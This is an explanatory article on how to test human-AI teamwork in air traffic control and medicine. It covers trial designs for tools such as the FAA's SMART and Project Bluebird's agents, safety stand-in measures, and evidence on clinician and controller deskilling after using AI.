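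In their letter, the lawmakers also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on November 13, three days after the expansion. It lasted nearly five hours and led to cancellations for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that the FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART, which does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The timing alone is no reason to doubt this. The lawmakers also asked what staff would do if SMART itself failed. That question remains important because planners used to depending on one combined display may find it hard to return to separate screens.

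The trade group Airlines for America praised the program when the FAA awarded the contract, but Reuters reports that airlines had privately worried about how the agency would choose which flights to move and whether the system could be ready by the fall. More accurate forecasts can't determine which airline should give way when two want the same slot, so SMART's recommendations depend partly on a judgment about fairness, which an accuracy test would not assess.

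### How to test a flow-management tool

A three-arm test of SMART is feasible because planners work in advance. Researchers could take past days and give planners only the schedules and forecasts available at the time. One group would plan without SMART and another with it, while a third set of plans would follow SMART's recommendations automatically. Researchers could then simulate the same traffic under each plan, using the weather that actually occurred, and compare delays, fuel use and overloaded sectors to see whether planners with SMART did better than either planners or SMART alone.

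A live trial could at least test for augmentation. The FAA could randomly select days when staff would plan without seeing SMART's recommendations, which the software would still record. Randomly selecting individual flights would not work, because moving one flight affects others. The gradual rollout would also have let the FAA compare centres that had SMART with centres still waiting for it, but the national expansion ended that opportunity.

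Hiding the recommendations on some days would also help researchers check SMART's forecasts. If SMART forecasts congestion and staff reroute flights to prevent it, a correct forecast looks wrong. On days when nobody acts on the forecast, researchers can compare it with what happened, as long as they allow for changes that planners made on their own.

### Project Bluebird and the trainee's examination

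Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, studies AI agents that issue instructions to individual aircraft. The agents practise in a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of UK en-route airspace where their mistakes endanger no one.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes one such agent, called Mallard. It chooses among preset lanes and flight levels, which gives it far fewer options than if it could choose any heading and level. Before committing to a plan, it tests the plan in the simulator under different conditions, such as a change in wind or a slow pilot response. If the plan would bring two aircraft too close together, Mallard looks for another. This makes its choices easier to follow than those of an agent that has learned only by trial and error, but the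 safety check can miss conflicts caused by winds or delays that the simulator doesn't cover.

Bluebird's researchers have also had human instructors assess agents against the curriculum for trainee controllers. This test is more demanding than counting losses of separation, because an agent could keep all aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart and still turn them too late, give needless instructions or hand them to the next sector in an awkward order. The controllers who watched AI agents in the study by Procter and colleagues objected to such late action.

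The curriculum was designed for people, so passing it may be weaker evidence of an AI's competence. An instructor who sees a trainee handle a dozen situations well can assume that the trainee will manage similar ones, because people's abilities tend to generalise in familiar ways. An AI agent may handle the same dozen and then fail on a slight variation that no person would find difficult. The digital twin can generate thousands of variations to help expose such failures, but instructors can't watch them all.

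Such an assessment provides only an AI-alone arm and a standard to judge it by. Showing synergy would require two more arms in which qualified controllers handle the same traffic, alone in one and with an agent in the other. Synergy would still be possible if the agent failed the assessment, because an agent too weak to run a sector could detect conflicts that a controller misses.

The project also plans live *shadow trials*, in which agents would receive real traffic but none of their instructions would reach an aircraft. These would test the agents on the variety and untidiness of real operations without putting anyone at risk. But if an agent would turn an aircraft left and the human controller turns it right, the real traffic from then on no longer shows what the agent's decision would have led to. The researchers could continue the agent's version in the digital twin, but the result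 would then be partly a simulation.

### A digital controller as a colleague

Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, have used simulations to study a digital controller that shares a sector with a person. Two people often run a busy sector, one directing the aircraft while the other plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. If the digital controller replaces one of them, comparing the new pair with a single controller doesn't show whether it performs as well as two people. As with double reading in breast screening, the test needs a fourth arm with two human controllers.

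The human and digital controllers could divide the work by task or, as in the Maastricht plans, by flight. Either way, as with mixed conflicts, each needs access to the other's plans. A controller may have decided to climb an aircraft in 2 minutes' time but not yet told anyone. A human colleague can often guess this from experience or ask. The software can account for the plan only if the controller has entered it or the software can infer it. Otherwise, it may clear another aircraft through the same level.

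This is why such simulations measure shared awareness as well as workload. To test awareness, researchers can freeze the simulation, hide the screen and ask controllers where the aircraft are and what will happen next. If the team includes a digital controller, they should also ask what it is about to do. To measure workload, researchers usually ask controllers to rate it, and sometimes also use measures such as heart rate.

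Good scores on workload and awareness would make a shared sector more promising, but they would not show synergy. A human controller may feel less busy because the digital controller is doing useful work, or because the human has stopped checking it. Synergy would still be possible with poor scores, since both measures got worse in the FAA simulation with paper and electronic strips without any sign that performance suffered.

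### Measuring safety when almost nothing goes wrong

Comparing rates of rare events takes a lot of data. If controllers lose separation once in every 10,000 hours of work and an AI halves that rate, a trial would need roughly 460,000 hours in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. In that time, there would be about 46 losses in the arm without AI and 23 in the other. A simulator study in which 20 controllers work for 10 hours each would produce an average of 0.02 losses, so it would almost certainly record none in either arm, whether or not the AI helped.

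Researchers can make simulated traffic much more dangerous than real traffic. With five conflicts an hour, 200 hours give controllers 1,000 chances to detect one. But controllers who meet a conflict every 12 minutes expect the next one and stay alert. They may catch an AI's mistakes more reliably than they would after weeks without any, so the study could underestimate over-reliance. Researchers can partly correct for this by having the AI perform well for a long period before it makes a single serious error. Each controller then provides only one useful observation, because a second error would no longer be a surprise.

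The alternative is to measure something more common that should be related to safety. Each such stand-in can mislead.

| Stand-in | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance between aircraft | Every encounter provides a figure | A smaller distance may reflect precision or personal style |
| Short-term conflict alerts | More common than losses of separation | Many are false or unnecessary |
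| How early the controller acts | Late action leaves fewer options | Very early action may resolve conflicts that would never have happened |
| Instructors' ratings | They cover planning, order and timing | Instructors may mark down safe but unfamiliar methods |
| Workload and awareness | They may reveal trouble before performance suffers | They can worsen while decisions improve |
| Flights above a sector's capacity | Suits planning tools such as SMART | The result depends on how the capacity was set |

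The average distance between aircraft is not enough to judge safety, because the number of dangerously close encounters also depends on how much the distances vary. Suppose that controllers working alone keep aircraft 9 nautical miles apart on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that with an AI the average falls to 7 and the standard deviation to 0.3. If the distances follow a bell curve, about one encounter in 30,000 is closer than 5 nautical miles without the AI, and practically none are with it. If the standard deviation had stayed at 1, about one in 44 would have been that close with the AI. Even the full distribution is an uncertain guide, because the worst encounters often have causes, such as a misheard instruction, that can't be seen in data from ordinary ones.

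Traffic levels also have to stay the same across the arms. If an AI makes each conflict easier to resolve, managers may let more aircraft into the sector. The rate of losses of separation might then stay the same, and a live comparison that ignored the extra flights would find no improvement even though the team had become more capable.

Finally, the pair may be better on one measure and worse on another. Suppose that in a set of difficult simulations, controllers alone lose separation 12 times and cause 900 minutes of delay. The AI alone has four losses and 1,100 minutes, and the pair has five losses and 700 minutes. The pair shows synergy on delay but not on separation, although the difference of one loss between the pair and the AI could easily be chance. If researchers choose the measure after seeing the results, they can report whichever conclusion they prefer.

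Researchers could instead decide beforehand how many extra losses of separation would be unacceptable, and compare delays only if the pair passes that test. The Swedish screening trial was similarly designed to show that interval cancers were at most 20% more common with AI. In air traffic control, ruling out a 20% rise in losses of separation would require around 400 losses in each arm, which only a simulator running difficult traffic could produce.

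## What long use does to human skill

A pair achieves synergy only if the person corrects enough of the AI's errors, and that ability may fade when the AI does most of the work. Suppose an AI is wrong in 15 of 100 cases. A doctor who corrects eight of those errors but wrongly overrules the AI in four other cases raises the pair's accuracy to 89%. If the doctor's skill fades, and they correct only five errors and wrongly overrule the AI in six cases, accuracy drops to 84%, below the 85% the AI achieves alone. The decline can easily go unnoticed because the AI still gets most cases right.

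The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, so automation removes the practice they need. They also need more skill than usual when they step in, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it by hand, which their successors will lack.

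### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known medical evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The usual measure of skill in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

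In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies done in roughly the three months before installation with unaided ones done in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies after installation at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the software.

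| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | none | 795 | 28.4% |
| After installation | off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After installation | on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous adenomas.

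In the last row of the table, the Polish doctors found adenomas slightly less often with the software than they had before they started using it, though this difference could be chance. This is puzzling because the same software raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial elsewhere. Either the doctors' own contribution had fallen by more than the software added, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Fewer adenomas would lower the later detection rates both with and without the software, even if the doctors had lost no skill.

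The patients may have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, even without the 400 the researchers left out. The researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could adjust only partly for such changes. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments carried by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could itself explain the fall. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had hurried.

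The fall was also uneven, at 12.1 and 8.4 points in the two centres with the highest initial rates and less than 4 points in the other two. Those two initial rates may have been high partly by chance, which would explain why they fell most but not why the overall rate fell.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Their attention might return much faster than a lost skill would.

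If unaided detection really fell, that would also change how we should read other trials of AI. In the later period, the software seemed to add 2.9 points only because doctors had become worse without it. A trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI can therefore exaggerate how much the AI helps. Researchers could avoid this by measuring unaided performance before anyone has used the AI, or in doctors who never have.

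### The dispute, and two later studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that the doctors may have reallocated their skill. If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor can spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. This could make the pair better, because the software can't mark a polyp that the camera never shows. But the Polish study has no data on how doctors divided their attention, and the detection rate with AI shows no such benefit.

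In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and which the Polish study did not count. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the loss could be greater for these lesions, since they take more effort to spot. They also described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for better-designed trials.

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, then took part in a Norwegian trial with a different design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

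| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Most of the inexperienced group's apparent gain arose because three doctors with low initial rates did only 56 of its 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish one but includes a fall of about 5 points.

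Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Other explanations are possible. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they paid it little attention, and doctors who ignore an AI are unlikely to come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, where much of the Polish loss may have occurred.

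A Japanese study fits poorly with the idea of a temporary effect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Doctors there worked both with and without AI, as in Poland, but their unaided detection did not decline, and those who started with high detection rates improved. However, the experience doctors gained over the three years could have hidden a small loss, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

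Results from American veterans' hospitals also make a large general loss less likely. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 hospitals with AI and 97 without. The AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. The study didn't test how doctors who used the AI performed without it, so they could have lost some unaided skill, but not enough to cancel the benefit, which is the size of loss the Polish figures would suggest. Overall, one disputed result supports deskilling in colonoscopy, while two studies found no lasting loss.

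### Never learning a skill, and learning the AI's mistakes

All 19 Polish doctors had learned colonoscopy long before they used AI, but future doctors may not have that advantage. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) reviews the risks to trainees. According to Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, the paper distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which a trainee never acquires an essential ability, and "mis-skilling", in which a trainee adopts the AI's errors.

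A before-and-after study can't detect never-skilling, because the trainee has no earlier skill to lose. Researchers would have to train one group with AI and another without it, then test both without AI. The Norwegian trial had no group that trained without AI. Its inexperienced doctors were no worse after using AI, but by the last phase they had about 17 months' more experience, and they might have improved more without it.

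AI may also help trainees learn. JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, mentions a study in which radiology residents who had read X-rays with AI made fewer errors. Laurah Turner, a medical educator quoted by JMIR, cautions that this study and the Polish one differ too much in participants, design and specialty to compare. An AI that points out a fracture the trainee has missed gives immediate feedback, which a busy supervisor often can't give. But if the AI marks the fracture before the trainee has looked, the trainee gets little practice in searching for fractures.

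The evidence for mis-skilling comes from experiments with laypeople. In Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants looked for signs of disease by judging whether pictures of fictional tissue contained more dark or more light cells. The simulated AI was right about every kind of picture except one, which it always got wrong. In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI. The table shows how often they misjudged the pictures that the AI got wrong.

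| Order | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
| Without AI, then with | 7% | 37% |

The task was easy, as the 7% shows. But people who had started with the AI kept making its mistake after it was removed, even though about 80% of all participants noticed that it made errors. The effect faded faster in the previous experiment, where the error rate fell from 35% to 18% once the AI was turned off, but that was still higher than the 5% among people who had never used it.

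Learning an AI's mistakes is particularly harmful to a pair because it makes their errors more correlated. A doctor who becomes less accurate may still catch many of the AI's errors, but one who has learned those errors will confirm them. It is unclear how far the experiments apply to doctors. The participants had learned the rule only minutes earlier, finished the experiment in one session, and were never told the right answers. Doctors have years of prior knowledge and sometimes learn from a biopsy that they were wrong.

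Warnings reduce the effect but don't remove it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people copied and learned fewer of the AI's mistakes when told how often it was wrong than when told how often it was right. In a later experiment, people given a general warning still made more errors than those who had worked without AI throughout.

### When automation fails in the control room

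A controller who has to take over from automation can struggle for two reasons. After years of supervising, they may have lost the skill of resolving conflicts. Or they may still have the skill, but after an hour of watching the computer work, they no longer know where the aircraft are and what they are about to do. Simulator experiments mostly test the second problem, because it can appear within a single session.

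In a typical experiment, people supervise reliable automation until it stops working. Researchers then measure how quickly the participants notice, how many conflicts they miss and how much they know about the traffic. The participants are often novices. For example, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested 204 students, half of whom used automation that did more of the work.

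*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that people generally cope worse with a failure if the automation had been doing more for them. In the experiments by Metzger and Parasuraman, even experienced controllers detected a conflict better without an aid than with one that got it wrong. In the FAA's simulation, more automation reduced certified controllers' awareness of the traffic. These studies were too short for the controllers to have lost their skill, so the likelier cause is that they had stopped following the traffic closely.

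Even a short delay matters. If two aircraft are on crossing paths at 480 knots, a controller who takes 2.5 minutes to notice the failure and understand the traffic situation may have to turn one of them twice as sharply as without the delay, and may have other conflicts to resolve.

A partial failure may be harder to handle than a complete one, because the controller must first work out which information is still reliable. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, interviewed 30 staff at three control centres about such failures. It used their accounts and earlier research to build a tool for predicting how people would recover. The tool helps planners prepare for failures, but interviews can't show how often controllers would miss a conflict.

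Much less is known about effects over months or years. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research on airline pilots whose manual flying skills had declined with heavy use of automation. Flying by hand is a different skill from spotting conflicts, so this is only indirect evidence about controllers. A direct test would be to give controllers the same unaided simulator exercises before new automation arrives and every six months afterwards, and compare their results with those of controllers at a centre without it. Deskilling would appear as a slow decline in performance, even when the controllers had directed the traffic from the start of the exercise and knew where every aircraft was.

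### Ways to keep the skill

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI off. No published trial appears to have compared doctors who do this with doctors who don't. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. But there was no decline under a similar arrangement in Japan. If the Polish decline was real, switching the AI off is not enough by itself to preserve skill. Doctors may also need to find out afterwards what they missed.

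Unaided sessions can reveal a decline in skill only across a group of doctors. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by a single doctor before the AI arrived, and as many afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%. Unaided sessions would also leave adenomas undetected in about eight more patients per 100, based on a meta-analysis cited by Budzyń and colleagues in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded videos.

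Doctors could instead record their own judgment of every case before seeing the AI's. They would then practice on each case, and patients would still benefit from the AI. The safety net in the German mammography study works roughly this way. But a doctor who knows that the AI will check the answer may look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. In experiments by Vicente and Matute, a period of unaided work did not protect people from a biased AI. No study has tested whether recording a judgment first preserves skill over years.

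*Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) proposes restricting trainees' access to AI until they have shown basic competence. This is a sensible precaution against never-skilling, but it is based on an analogy with aviation, not on a trial.

Planted test cases would give people practice at catching the AI's errors, which are rare in normal work. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 33 cancers at the US rate. If the AI misses 15% of them, the radiologist has about five chances a year to catch such a miss. A department could add old mammograms with known cancers and a deliberately wrong AI result, then tell the radiologist the answer right after the reading. Airport security staff already see fake weapons in X-rays of bags for similar reasons. Radiologists who expect planted cancers may recall more healthy women for more tests. In air traffic control, fake aircraft on a live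 radar screen could distract from real ones, so planted conflicts belong in a simulator.

Another idea is to give support only when a controller needs it, so that the controller works by hand the rest of the time. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, tested this at Delft with 18 students and staff members, and analysed the results of 16. To prevent overload, their system counted decisions that solved one conflict but created another, rather than measuring workload. After one, two or three of these decisions, depending on the condition, it showed suggested solutions for 30 seconds.

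At the most sensitive setting, support was on 24% of the time. Participants created about eight new conflicts per run, fewer than when they worked alone, but the automation by itself created only three. By this measure, the experiment showed augmentation but not synergy. But the measure may be unfair to the participants, because they often created a conflict on purpose and planned to resolve it later. The system had no information about these plans and suggested something different, which frustrated them. Support did not significantly reduce their workload.

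The experiment didn't test whether adaptive support preserves skill, and it may not. If support appears whenever traffic becomes difficult, controllers practise only on easy traffic, and a failure during a busy period would force them to handle difficult traffic they are out of practice with. IJtsma and colleagues suggest helping controllers take in information and leaving the decisions to them, which would also preserve more of their practice.

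*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates controllers' vigilance from brain activity and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation accordingly. The researchers tested it on 14 people. It might keep controllers aware of the traffic during a shift, but it would not necessarily maintain their skill over years.

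Failure drills come closest to the task that Bainbridge worried about. Instructors can stop the automation during heavy traffic in a simulator and measure how long controllers take to notice and how many conflicts they miss. An announced drill tests only whether controllers can still do the work by hand. Testing whether they would notice a failure requires a surprise drill after a long reliable period, which is hard to repeat. Drills must also be frequent enough to maintain the skill, but without long-term studies of controllers, nobody can say whether that means monthly or yearly.
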